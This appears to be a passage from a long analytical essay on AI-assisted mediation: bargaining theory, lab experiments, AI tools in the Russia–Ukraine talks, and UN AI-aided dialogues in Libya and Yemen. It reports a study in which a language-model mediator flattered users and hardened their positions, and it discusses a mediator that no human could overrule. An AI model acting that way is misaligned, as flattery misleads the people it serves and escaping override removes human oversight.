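The rule doesn't require artificial intelligence, however, since a lookup table and a random number generator would be enough to implement it. AI would be useful for applying the rule to a real dispute, for example by estimating what a war would destroy or drafting terms worth 0.7 to one side. But the more judgement a system exercises, the harder it is for the parties to check that it is following the rule.

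The moral case for the rule resembles the case for never paying ransoms, since both accept a terrible outcome in some cases to have fewer of them overall. But here a random draw decides which pairs of countries fight, even though a better outcome is available at that moment. Most of the people who would die in the war did not agree to the procedure, even if their governments did. Nor could anyone identify the particular wars that the rule had prevented.

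A milder penalty, such as a delay in the talks, doesn't work in this example, though it would be easier to defend. War deters bluffing because it hurts a bluffer more than a side that really is strong, while a delay would hurt both equally. To deter bluffing, the delay would have to lower a side's payoff by about 0.25, and a strong side would then do better by fighting from the start.

The commitment would also have to bind the people who run the machine. If a developer or a host government could restart the talks, both sides would expect it to do so as troops began to move, and they would again have reason to bluff. So the rule works only if nobody can overrule the system, even when most people would want to. Few governments would agree to that, and it conflicts with the common demand that people always be able to stop an AI.

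Even a machine that nobody could overrule would not bind the two sides. In the example, the mediator withdraws only when both sides have claimed to be strong, so each learns from her withdrawal that the other is strong. Both would then prefer an equal split to war and could arrange one themselves. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that each side fights because it expects the other to. In real disputes mediators do quit, and Hörner and colleagues argue that both mediators and disputants see the value of being able to commit to quitting, but the sides can usually still negotiate through some other channel.

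### Students against a computer

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory on 144 people, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College in New York. Pairs bargained over 100 points, with the same war payoffs as in the example. Each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a 1/3 chance in the other half. The computer paired players anonymously and changed the pairs every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

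Each participant played under several arrangements. In one, the two players sent each other a message ("strong", "weak" or silence) and then made their demands. In another, they sent the message privately to a computer that followed the best rule from the theory. The rule stayed on a screen at the front of the room throughout. In a third, another participant mediated without a fixed rule. The human mediators earned 60 points if both players accepted a proposal, 20 if either refused and 40 for withdrawing.

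| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Computer mediator, best case in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit it, *q* = 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Pairs that reach peace, *q* = 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admit it, *q* = 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that reach peace, *q* = 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

The computer mediator made weak players about twice as honest but did not make peace more common. Human mediators did about eight percentage points worse than direct messages after Casella and colleagues controlled for session type and player experience.

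Part of the explanation is that the rule leaves a strong player who receives a proposal of 50 points exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting if everyone tells the truth. If one weak player in ten bluffs, the strong player's opponent is slightly more likely to be weak, and the value of fighting rises from 50 points to about 50.3. A strong player who calculates correctly will then refuse every equal split, so a small amount of lying causes a large drop in peace.

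Even complete honesty doesn't guarantee the higher rate of peace. If strong players expect other strong players to refuse an equal split, accepting it only matters when the opponent is weak, and fighting a weak opponent gives them a higher payoff. So all strong players refuse, and peace falls from 87.5% to about 56%. The same published rule therefore supports several stable patterns of behaviour, and nothing in it makes players more likely to settle on the peaceful one.

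In the experiment, honest strong players refused more than a third of the equal splits they received. The theory predicts even more refusals when some players lie. Casella and colleagues considered whether caution about risk explained the acceptances, but players who behaved cautiously elsewhere in the experiment were no more likely to accept. A simpler explanation is that mistakes reduced earnings only slightly. Given how the others played, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak players lost less than 5% of their best possible earnings by not choosing perfectly, though together these small errors led to many wars.

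The sessions with fewer strong players failed because weak players still bluffed, and the computer withdrew whenever both players reported being strong. The fine balance was not the problem in these sessions, since the rule hid no information. The computer withdrew from 228 of 720 pairings, but would have withdrawn from only 107 if every weak player had been honest.

The human mediators gave some support to Kydd's view of peacemakers. After two reports of strength, they withdrew 35% of the time in sessions where the rule required them to withdraw 50% of the time, and 50% of the time in sessions where it required them to withdraw every time. They also withdrew 16% to 21% of the time when both players had admitted weakness and an equal split would have suited them both. The mediators were untrained students who received a safe payment for withdrawing, so the comparison is weak evidence about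 professional diplomats.

In the experiment, a machine mediator's ability to keep to its rule produced honesty, as the theory predicts, but this was not enough for peace. The parties also had to trust each other's honesty and follow a delicate piece of reasoning. Governments would have more at stake than students and would calculate more carefully, but that would make the balance more fragile, because a strong side that calculates carefully refuses as soon as it suspects any bluffing. Governments would also disagree about *q*, *θ* and *p*, which the experimenters announced to the students.

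A designer could choose a rule that tolerates mistakes better. In the example, a mediator who never hides a weak side's weakness can still achieve 80% peace in theory, 7.5 percentage points less than with hiding, and a little lying doesn't make honest strong sides refuse her proposals. But the sessions with *q* at 1/3 used a rule without hiding and still fell far short, so tolerating mistakes would not be enough on its own.

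### Does better mediation encourage arming?

Hörner and colleagues take each side's strength as given, but governments choose how much to arm, partly based on how they expect a dispute to end. If peace talks make war less likely, a government risks less by arming and starting a quarrel. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds this decision to the model by letting each side secretly pay to become strong before the dispute begins.

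Direct peace talks then make war less likely for any given level of arms, but they also lead more sides to arm. When the cost of arming is moderate, the second effect is larger, and the total risk of war is higher than with no talks. Meirowitz and colleagues note evidence of a similar problem with humanitarian intervention, where the expectation of outside help may have emboldened weaker groups to start conflicts.

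A mediator who hides weakness has the opposite effect. In the example, with the best direct talks, a strong side expects 0.54 and a weak side 0.40, so being strong is worth 0.14. With the mediator, they expect 0.525 and 0.4375, so being strong is worth less than 0.09. A government that could arm secretly at a cost of 0.1 would therefore do so if it expected direct talks, but not if it expected the mediator. The rule that makes it unprofitable to pose as strong also reduces the reward for becoming strong.

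An AI that only helped enemies talk, for instance by translating and passing on messages, could therefore encourage arming in this model even if it helped in every dispute it handled. Confidential mediation would do better, but Casella and colleagues point out that it relies on hiding weakness, which proved fragile in their experiment. The model also assumes that arming is secret. Visible weapons may deter an attack, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open how inspections or spying would affect the results.

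### Language models as mediators

The computer in the Columbia experiment received one of three messages and looked up the answer. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can instead follow a dispute in ordinary language and write to the people involved. Researchers have begun to compare them with human mediators, though in disputes much smaller than wars.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an online experiment in which a buyer and a seller argue over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Human participants played the 164 sellers, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always played the buyer. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an untrained person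 recruited online, and some had GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with a smaller version of GPT-5 deciding when to step in.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

Chance could easily produce differences this large (*p* = 0.53). With groups this small, the 11-point gap between AI and human mediators is compatible with a true difference anywhere from a 30-point advantage for the AI to an 8-point disadvantage. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether AI mediation makes agreement more likely.

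It provides better evidence about tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before an AI intervention to 0.18 after it, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. Negative emotion did not fall significantly with human mediators or at comparable moments in the unmediated disputes. Positive emotion rose after AI interventions, but the difference from the other groups was not statistically significant. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness and fear, which were also part of the negative score.

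The AI also suggested trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund while both sides updated their reviews. When the two sides had different priorities, and so more to gain from trading, pairs with the AI tended to score more points in total than pairs with a human mediator, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). Disputes without agreement scored zero, so the totals reflect both how often pairs reached a deal and how good the deals were.

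The human mediators in that study had no training. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (June 2026), Bergen and Kraus used professional mediators, but only for the private conversation that a mediator holds with each party before talks begin. They asked 38 students to prepare for an argument with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes with a system built on GPT-4o, and eighteen with a professional.

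Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose in both groups. But Bergen and Kraus tested for change within each group, and in groups this small, similar gains do not establish that the two kinds of mediator are equally good. The AI was also instructed not to mention being an AI unless someone asked, so the trust scores are weak evidence about how people would treat a mediator that disclosed it was an AI.

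The system inferred what the students wanted more accurately than the professionals did, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. That skill would be valuable to any mediator, but it would also worry a government trying to hide how much it was prepared to concede.

The AI's main fault was flattery. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 points) and less important after talking to a professional (down 0.36). A mediator that agrees with each side in private can make both less willing to compromise when they negotiate.

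Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions so that the system would challenge vague answers and ask students how realistic their hopes were. With 22 new students, the rate of affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust rose less than before, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, this could be chance, or people may trust a mediator less when it argues with them, even if the arguing helps them.

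### What small disputes can show about wars

These experiments are useful tests of skill. A system that can't calm an angry seller or notice an obvious trade is unlikely to help two foreign ministries. A system that flatters students may well do the same with presidents. Both trials used models that were already dated when the results appeared, so they probably understate how well current systems can handle a conversation.

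The experiments with language models did not test credibility, though. Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' priorities before the dispute began, so the mediators never had to persuade anyone to reveal a secret. In the roommate study, nobody negotiated, and the students gained nothing by misleading the system. In a war, each government would have strong reasons to deceive the mediator and to find out what it had learned from the enemy. A government might write thousands of practice messages to see which produced better terms.

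The stakes in these experiments differ from those of a war in kind as well as in size. A seller who walked away lost a bonus of at most $3 and never met the buyer again, while a government has to live next to its enemy, answer to its own army and voters, and worry about who will be stronger in five years. None of the experiments included a promise that someone would later want to break, a problem that often keeps long wars going.

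Casella and colleagues' game is the least realistic of the three because players could not converse and had only a few possible messages, but it is the only one in which they could profit from deceiving the mediator. Many deceived it, even though the computer had no stake in the outcome and its rule was displayed on the wall. A better test of a language model would give both sides real secrets, pay them for successful bluffs and tell them that the mediator was an AI.

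## AI in the negotiations over Ukraine

AI already plays a small part in the negotiations between Russia and Ukraine. Secrets and promises, which were missing from the laboratory disputes, matter a great deal in these negotiations. Since early 2025, American researchers have used AI to look for terms that both governments might accept. In November 2026, one of Russia's negotiators explained how AI can tilt a draft agreement towards Russia. The AI is not a mediator in either case.

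### What divides the two sides

Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, for the first time since February. They discussed a prisoner exchange, security guarantees (including some for Russia) and the postwar future "amid a crisis of trust", according to Meduza's *Three days of Ukraine peace talks and diplomatic meetings* (2026). In *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace*, Raufoglu saw a modest humanitarian breakthrough but little progress towards ending the war.

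Even the humanitarian part of the talks has been slow. By 7 December the two sides had still not carried out the large prisoner exchange they had agreed on, according to Kommersant's *Kremlin Does Not Expect a New Round of Ukraine Talks Before the End of the Year* (2026). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that day that there was no firm agreement to meet again before the New Year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled. A week earlier, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had announced a December meeting with American and European officials. The Ukrainian news report *No Specific Dates, but Moscow "Hopes"* (2026) adds that Washington wanted a peace deal by early January, and that European diplomats feared the hurry would put pressure mainly on Ukraine.

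On 25 November, Jared Kushner, who has negotiated for the United States, said that Russia fears a build-up of forces near its borders and that Ukraine refuses to be left without guarantees against another attack. Each side wants protection from what the other might do after signing. This is a commitment problem, which better drafting alone can't solve. European governments have reportedly agreed on a plan to lift sanctions gradually as Russia carries out a settlement, which would give Russia something to lose by breaking it. An AI system could have suggested such a plan, but only the governments that control the sanctions can put it into effect.

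### A simulator for peace terms

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, runs an online tool for assembling a peace agreement and seeing how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would probably react. According to *Strategic Headwinds*, the CSIS research series behind the tool, the team collected peace proposals published since January 2024, including Ukraine's official Peace Formula and plans from outside experts and other countries. They then used AI to help reduce these to 20 possible terms covering territory, security, economics and justice.

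The scores come from policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, whom CSIS asked to rate the terms for each of the four parties on two scales from 0 to 10. "Satisfaction" is how well a term serves a party's core interests, and "negotiability" is how willing the party is to compromise on it. The team combined the answers using Bayesian item response theory, a statistical method best known for its use in scoring exams. The method can adjust for an expert who gives everything high marks, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

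A user of the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* drags terms into a draft, and symbols show which parties support, oppose or might negotiate each one. A chart then shows each party's overall satisfaction against a red line, below which that party would probably abandon the talks. CSIS bases the line on what the party could expect without an agreement, so it corresponds to the value of war in Fearon's model. The simulator is therefore an attempt to map the bargaining range. If a draft falls short, a button highlights the terms most likely to improve it.

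The choice of terms matters as much as the scores. Three of the four territorial terms would leave Russia in control of occupied land or recognise its claim to that land. The fourth would return the parts of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine held in early 2025, which Russia said that April it had retaken. None would require a full Russian withdrawal. Users can leave out all the territorial terms, but they can't add one of their own.

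The experts also rated terms one at a time, but the parties would accept or reject a settlement as a whole. Ukraine might give up its hopes of joining NATO only in return for binding defence agreements with Western countries. Both terms are on the list, but separate scores cannot show that one depends on the other.

CSIS reports no test of its scores against terms that a government has accepted or refused, so for now the red lines are informed guesses. A full test isn't possible until the war ends, but the team could publish predictions of which proposals each government will reject in the next round and then count how many came true.

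The experts' estimates of each side's red lines are guesses about what governments have most reason to hide, and outside specialists form their views partly from what governments say and do in public. If Russia bluffs successfully, the experts will put its red line too high, and the simulator will then recommend concessions that Russia doesn't need. A negotiating team can still use the tool to find where its members disagree or which trades deserve a closer look, but the tool does not solve the problem of private information.

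### Asking a language model for a treaty

CSIS has also had language models write peace terms. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen gave commercial models the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, along with 79 news articles about possible talks over Ukraine. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and the model then writes an answer based on them. This reduces the risk that the model makes things up.

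They first asked the model to identify common features of past agreements, then to summarise the articles on Ukraine, and then to list obstacles to a deal. After that, they asked for three draft agreements of increasing scope, and later for a fourth that would suit Ukraine better.

| Draft | Territory | Ukraine's security |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Russian forces withdraw; competing claims stay unresolved | No guarantees and no outside monitoring |
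| Moderate | Russian forces withdraw, but Ukraine does not recover all its prewar land | Neutrality, a buffer zone, a non-aggression pact with Russia and international monitoring |
| Comprehensive | Russian forces withdraw, and Russia recognises Ukraine's sovereignty over its territory | A mutual defence pact with Russia |
| Comprehensive, rewritten for Ukraine | Much the same | No pact with Russia; non-aligned for now, with the option of joining NATO later |

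The minimalist draft, though short, would require Russia to give up the land it has captured and offers it almost nothing in return, so it would probably be the hardest of the three for Russia to accept. The moderate draft seems to have Russian troops leave Ukraine even though Ukraine does not recover all its land. Reynolds and Jensen noticed inconsistencies over territory and changed their prompts to reduce them. They also noted that the fourth draft is unclear about how a non-aligned country could plan to join an alliance.

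The strangest proposal is the defence pact, which would oblige Ukraine and its invader, Russia, to defend each other. The source material may partly explain it. Most wars since 1989 have been civil wars, and their settlements often merge the opposing forces into one army because the two sides must go on living in one country, which Ukraine and Russia don't intend to do.

The models did identify the main issues correctly, including territory, security guarantees, and domestic groups that might sabotage a deal. Reynolds and Jensen were somewhat encouraged by how well this matched academic research on peace agreements. But the models had probably read much of that research in training, so the match is weak evidence that they can analyse a new case. The models dated from early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer obvious errors.

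In the fourth draft, one further instruction removed the pact with Russia and reopened the way to NATO. Reynolds and Jensen recommend such steering, and advise structuring questions so that the answers fit Ukraine's core interests. They warn that without precise prompts, the models may drift towards compromises that serve neither American nor Ukrainian interests. This is sensible advice for officials in Kyiv or Washington, but it means that Reynolds and Jensen were building an adviser for one side, which can be faulted for proposing an even-handed compromise.

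### Dmitriev's question

Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and a special envoy of President Vladimir Putin, spoke about AI on 27 November 2026 at a Moscow conference organised by the Russian bank Sberbank. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Putin's Negotiator Dmitriev Says He Consults AI About a Peace Agreement With Ukraine* (2026), he suggested asking an AI system how to make an agreement reflect the Russian position more fully, and how to argue more strongly for Russia's concerns and resolve them. He called AI a very important tool for this and praised Russian models, but did not say which ones he used.

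Ukrainian outlets presented Dmitriev's remarks as an admission about how he prepares for talks. *Dmitriev Allows for the Use of Russian Neural Networks in Negotiations* (2026), published by Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, described them as an account of what AI could do, such as drafting an agreement from supplied data or finding more arguments for Russia. It also reported his warning that people must check the results and make the decisions. The quoted words fit either reading, and they do not show that AI changed any particular document in the Abu Dhabi talks.

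Reynolds and Jensen had asked for a deal closer to Ukraine's interests, much as Dmitriev recommended asking for one closer to Russia's. The CSIS series is the closest American counterpart to his remarks, and it aims to help policymakers in Washington, Kyiv and Brussels. In October 2025, CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* applied the institute's surveys and AI model to a possible American proposal. This is outside research, though, and does not show that American officials used AI in the talks. Other delegations may well do what Dmitriev described without saying so publicly.

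Two days before his remarks on negotiation, Dmitriev claimed that Russia leads the world in energy available for AI. Life.ru reported that he cited as evidence an answer from Grok, an American model, which ranked Russia first. The example shows a risk in using any AI as a neutral authority, since a party can ask several models its question in several ways and publish only the answer it likes.

### Two advisers and one gap

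An AI that works for one delegation is not a third party, even if it gives balanced answers. The delegation decides what information the AI gets, which questions to ask it and who sees the answers. If Dmitriev's system predicted that Russia would fight on for years, Ukraine would have no more reason to believe this than if Dmitriev had said it himself.

Partisan advisers could still make a settlement easier to reach by correcting their own side's mistakes. In the $100 game from the first section, a fight costs each player $20. If both players think they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects $60 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. A deal becomes possible once their two estimates average less than 70%. If each adviser could bring its own side's estimate down from 80% to 65%, the two sides would still disagree about who was winning, but each would expect $45 from fighting, which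 leaves $10 to bargain over.

Advisers who flatter could do the opposite. If they raised both estimates from 65% to 75%, the bargaining range would disappear. The students who prepared for a roommate dispute with GPT-4o came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, and a minister who asks only for better arguments may be affected similarly. The minister could instead ask what the other side fears most, or which Russian demand would harm Ukraine least. The same system could answer either kind of question, so its effect on the talks depends heavily on what the delegations ask.

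Even excellent advice would not close the whole gap, because each AI adviser would have access to its own government's secrets but could only estimate the other's. Two accurate systems could therefore reach different conclusions about the same war. If the two delegations shared one system, that would raise the question of who runs it. A delegation that relies on a foreign model also depends on the company that supplies it and on that company's government, which may be one reason Dmitriev stressed Russian models.

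### How good and how neutral is the advice?

In July 2025, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on negotiation and on countries emerging from conflict, published a test of six leading AI models. IFIT's researchers wrote three prompts based on real situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico, and collected the answers on 26 June. Two teams of five independently scored each answer from 0 to 10 on ten dimensions drawn from professional practice, such as whether the model carried out due diligence and disclosed risks. Experienced practitioners from ten countries then reviewed the findings' practical implications.

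| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 37.8 |
| Grok | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT | 24.8 |
| Mistral | 23.3 |
| Claude | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 |

The average score was 27, and IFIT concluded that all six models gave dangerous advice without the basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. A person who follows a confident but careless answer about how to negotiate with an armed group could be killed. Three prompts are too few to rank the models reliably.

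The low scores may also reflect the models' default behaviour more than their abilities. A good mediator would begin by asking who the parties are, what they have tried and who could get hurt, but chatbots in 2025 usually answered at once. IFIT urged developers to change their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour in every conversation, which suggests it thought part of the problem was easy to fix. A foreign ministry can write its own instructions and supply the background that an ordinary user leaves out.

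IFIT began a wider initiative on AI and conflict resolution in August 2025. The scores describe products as they were in June 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since then. The scores therefore don't show how current systems would perform, but they are a good reason to test those systems before relying on them.

A model could satisfy every item on IFIT's list and still lean towards one country. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS looked for such leanings in their 2025 *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B, on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances.

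Qwen2, Gemini and the smallest of Meta's Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude and GPT-4o did. All seven models treated countries differently to some degree, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A Russian official and an American official could therefore have received different advice from the same model about similar crises.

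It is hard to say which side such a difference favours. Advice to show restraint might help Russia avoid a damaging mistake, or might lead it to drop a threat that would have worked. The difference also doesn't show a preference for one settlement over another. Even so, a delegation that learned of it would have an obvious reason to distrust the model as a mediator. Testers could check a current system for the same difference by swapping the countries' names in a scenario and comparing the answers.

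The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2024), Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes on Palestinians, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes on Kurds. The estimates were about 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's language. A simpler check on GPT-4 showed the same tendency.

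This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model learns from different texts in each language, and those texts often report a war differently. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models that can look up sources may give more consistent figures. But if two delegations consult the same system, each in its own language, they could still come away with different accounts of the same attack. They would then have less common ground than before, and each would believe that a neutral machine had supported its account. A mediator can guard against this by asking each factual question in both languages and showing both delegations all the answers.

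### Who should control a mediator's tools

Professional mediators have mostly asked for help with their workload. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop that CSIS held with the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators struggled most with the number of actors in modern conflicts and the scattered information about them. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation.

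Atalan and colleagues therefore want AI to work within procedures that the mediator controls. It could summarise documents, translate, explore scenarios and help to monitor a signed agreement, while people make the political judgements. They recommend tests designed for mediation, training and operating rules for mediators, and a first pilot limited to simulating scenarios. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), a report published in Oxford, also assumes that people will lead the work, but it describes a role for AI in helping both the mediators and the warring parties make decisions.

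The caution is reasonable because a leaked secret or a badly translated offer could end a negotiation and couldn't be taken back. IFIT's scores suggest that professionals were right not to let the models of 2025 replace their own judgement.

But control by the mediator protects the parties only if they trust the mediator. The United States convened the Abu Dhabi talks while pressing for a deal by early January, and CSIS's simulator assigns it separate interests and a separate red line. An AI tool under American control would serve American aims. If the mediator can overrule the system or rewrite its proposals, the system loses the advantage that a machine has in Hörner and colleagues' theory, and the parties must trust the mediator as much as they would without the system.

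Caution also has drawbacks that a meeting of mediators may underestimate. Delegations can already use AI to argue for their own side, and limiting mediators' use of it wouldn't stop that. Many disputes also have no skilled mediator, so comparing AI with the best human practice is misleading. Hale, Kim and colleagues found in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* that participants rated a GPT model's interventions as more effective than those of novice human mediators. These ratings were only opinions about small disputes, so they support running more trials but not putting an AI in charge of peace talks.

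Such trials could include systems that both sides control jointly. Russia and Ukraine could use one to reconcile their lists of prisoners for the exchange agreed in Abu Dhabi. Both delegations would approve its instructions and see everything it produced, and each could check the results against its own records. An error would be painful for the families, but the two sides could find and correct it. By contrast, if Ukraine gave up land because an AI mediator gave it a false warning about Russia's resolve, it might never learn of the mistake.

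## AI-assisted public dialogues in Libya, Yemen, Israel and Palestine

Even if two delegations trust an AI system and sign what it helped them write, the people who must live under the agreement may refuse it. Colombia's government and the FARC, a guerrilla army, negotiated for four years and signed a peace agreement in September 2016. On 2 October, voters rejected it by 6,438,552 to 6,382,901, a margin of 0.4% of the valid votes. Only 37% of the electorate took part. Yes had led in all eight polls from the month before, by 62% to 38% in the last one.

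Opponents, led by the former president Álvaro Uribe, objected that guerrillas would avoid prison and that the FARC would automatically get seats in Congress. Many voters followed their political loyalties, so Uribe's supporters tended to oppose the peace process, while supporters of President Juan Manuel Santos, who had promoted the talks, tended to favour it. Policies also had less support when people linked them to the FARC. Some researchers think voters struggled with the agreement's language. A hurricane flooded the northern coast, where Yes was popular, but a later analysis concluded that the lost turnout probably did not change the result. The negotiators then revised the agreement, and Congress approved it without a second referendum.

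A language model could have explained the text in plain Spanish, and the negotiators might have learned of the anger over prison sentences from a large consultation. Neither would have removed the distrust of the FARC. If people judge a proposal by who made it, they may also judge it differently when an AI made it.

### A thousand Libyans in one chat

Libya's warring sides agreed to a ceasefire in October 2020. Stephanie Williams, an American diplomat who led the UN mission, then brought Libyan politicians and activists together to plan a transitional government and elections. In January 2021 she questioned 1,000 Libyans at once in an online chat. Most lived in Libya, across all its regions, and the rest lived abroad.

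The UN used Remesh, a commercial platform, for this and similar dialogues. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) describes a method in which moderators choose the topics, participants write answers and vote on other people's, and algorithms estimate the overall result. Because nobody can vote on hundreds of answers, each person sees a small sample, and the software predicts their other votes from the pattern of votes so far. The moderators then review the results and decide what to ask next.

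UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), the UN mission's own account, reports that 76% of participants wanted national elections on 24 December 2021, 69% wanted a single interim government until then, and all supported the ceasefire. Unanimity among 1,000 people from a country just out of civil war probably reflects who took part or how the mission summarised the answers. In any case, people who answer an open invitation to an online chat are not a random sample. Colombia's pollsters tried to draw representative samples and still got the result wrong.

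Williams promised to use the answers in every part of the talks. According to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025), she took the findings back to the negotiating parties and presented them to the UN Security Council. Wählisch and Kufus had both worked on such projects at the UN. The mission also published the results of its dialogues so that the public could compare them with what the politicians agreed.

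In the interview *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya* (Costa, 2025), Williams says the mission held five dialogue sessions over five months, mainly with young people. She wanted to counter false stories on social media, including the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections. The dialogues gave her evidence that many other Libyans also wanted elections, which she could use against politicians who preferred to stay in office.

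The pressure was not enough, and the election did not take place. The negotiators had chosen its date before the January chat, so the participants were endorsing an existing plan. Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN was still promoting a road map towards elections. Better software would hardly have changed that, because the mediator knew what the participants wanted but had no means of making Libya's leaders carry it out.

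The UN has since combined a small group with a large consultation. About 120 Libyans met for six months in a "Structured Dialogue" and produced nearly 600 recommendations. They had time to argue, which participants in a fast online chat do not have. UNSMIL says it also gathered ideas from more than 10,400 people through surveys and other means.

### Who could answer in Yemen

The UN envoy for Yemen had tried the method first. On 8 and 9 June 2020, more than 500 Yemenis spent three hours online discussing a ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian aid. *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, published by the envoy's office, calls this the technology's first use in an active UN mediation. Unlike the later Libyan dialogues, the Yemeni one was open only to selected people from civil society and non-governmental organisations.

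The office interviewed two participants. Both valued the anonymity, and Ahmed Baider, a journalist in the capital, Sana'a, said people had talked freely. But he had to keep refreshing the page because the internet was slow. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organisation, left most of the open-ended questions unanswered because the chat moved on too quickly. The software could estimate how she would have voted on other people's answers, but it could not fill in her missing ones.

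The Finnish peace organisation CMI changed the format for a consultation in early 2025, using a WhatsApp chatbot to ask ten open questions. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) reports that 150 young people from 17 of Yemen's 21 governorates took part, and 94% of them answered every question. They could reply whenever they had a connection, and about 60% of the replies were voice messages, which helped people who found writing difficult. An AI model transcribed the recordings. After the answers were translated into English, a tool called Talk to the City grouped them by theme and linked each summary to the answers it was based on.

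The questions were about a plan for Yemen in 2040 that representatives of the main parties had already written with CMI's help. About 77% of the young people viewed it favourably, though many made their support conditional on how the parties would carry it out. The same parties had nominated the participants, so their support is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what other young Yemenis think.

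The disagreements are more informative. Participants split almost evenly on whether reconciliation was possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helped, and whether democracy or stability should come first. A mediator who had seen only the 77% figure would have missed these divisions. But publishing them carries a risk. *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures* (Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus, 2023), which studied other CMI dialogues in Yemen and Libya, warns that more data can deepen a deadlock when people associate the facts with painful grievances.

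CMI's staff checked the groupings against the original answers and found most of them accurate. One of the errors was confusing federalism with decentralisation, a serious mistake in Yemen, where an earlier national dialogue collapsed in 2014 amid disputes over federalism and power-sharing. Kufus, who advises CMI, reports the error, but a busier team might have passed it on to the parties.

### Common ground among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

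The UN dialogues collected opinions. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) went further by using AI to help write joint statements during a war. From April to July 2024, they worked with more than 100 peacebuilders from the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. The peacebuilders took part in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

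Each group first met separately to discuss its values, its hopes and its red lines, meaning behaviour it would not accept. The Israeli Jews went first because of the imbalance of power between the sides. One of their red lines was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. The facilitators worried that this would prevent any discussion of why the attack happened, so they agreed that participants could explain its causes but not call it morally right. Each side's top three red lines for the other roughly matched limits that the other had set for itself, and the organisers told the groups this before they met each other.

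About 120 people joined the final, trilingual round. They answered questions and voted on each other's answers on Remesh, and the software then looked for answers that people on every side would accept. For each answer *s* it calculated

*a*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) = the lowest share of agreement with *s* in any group.

If 80 people from one group all agree with an answer and 40 from another all reject it, overall support is 67% but this score is zero, so a larger group cannot outvote a smaller one. The team added answers picked by a second method, adapted from the one the social network X uses to select fact-checking notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

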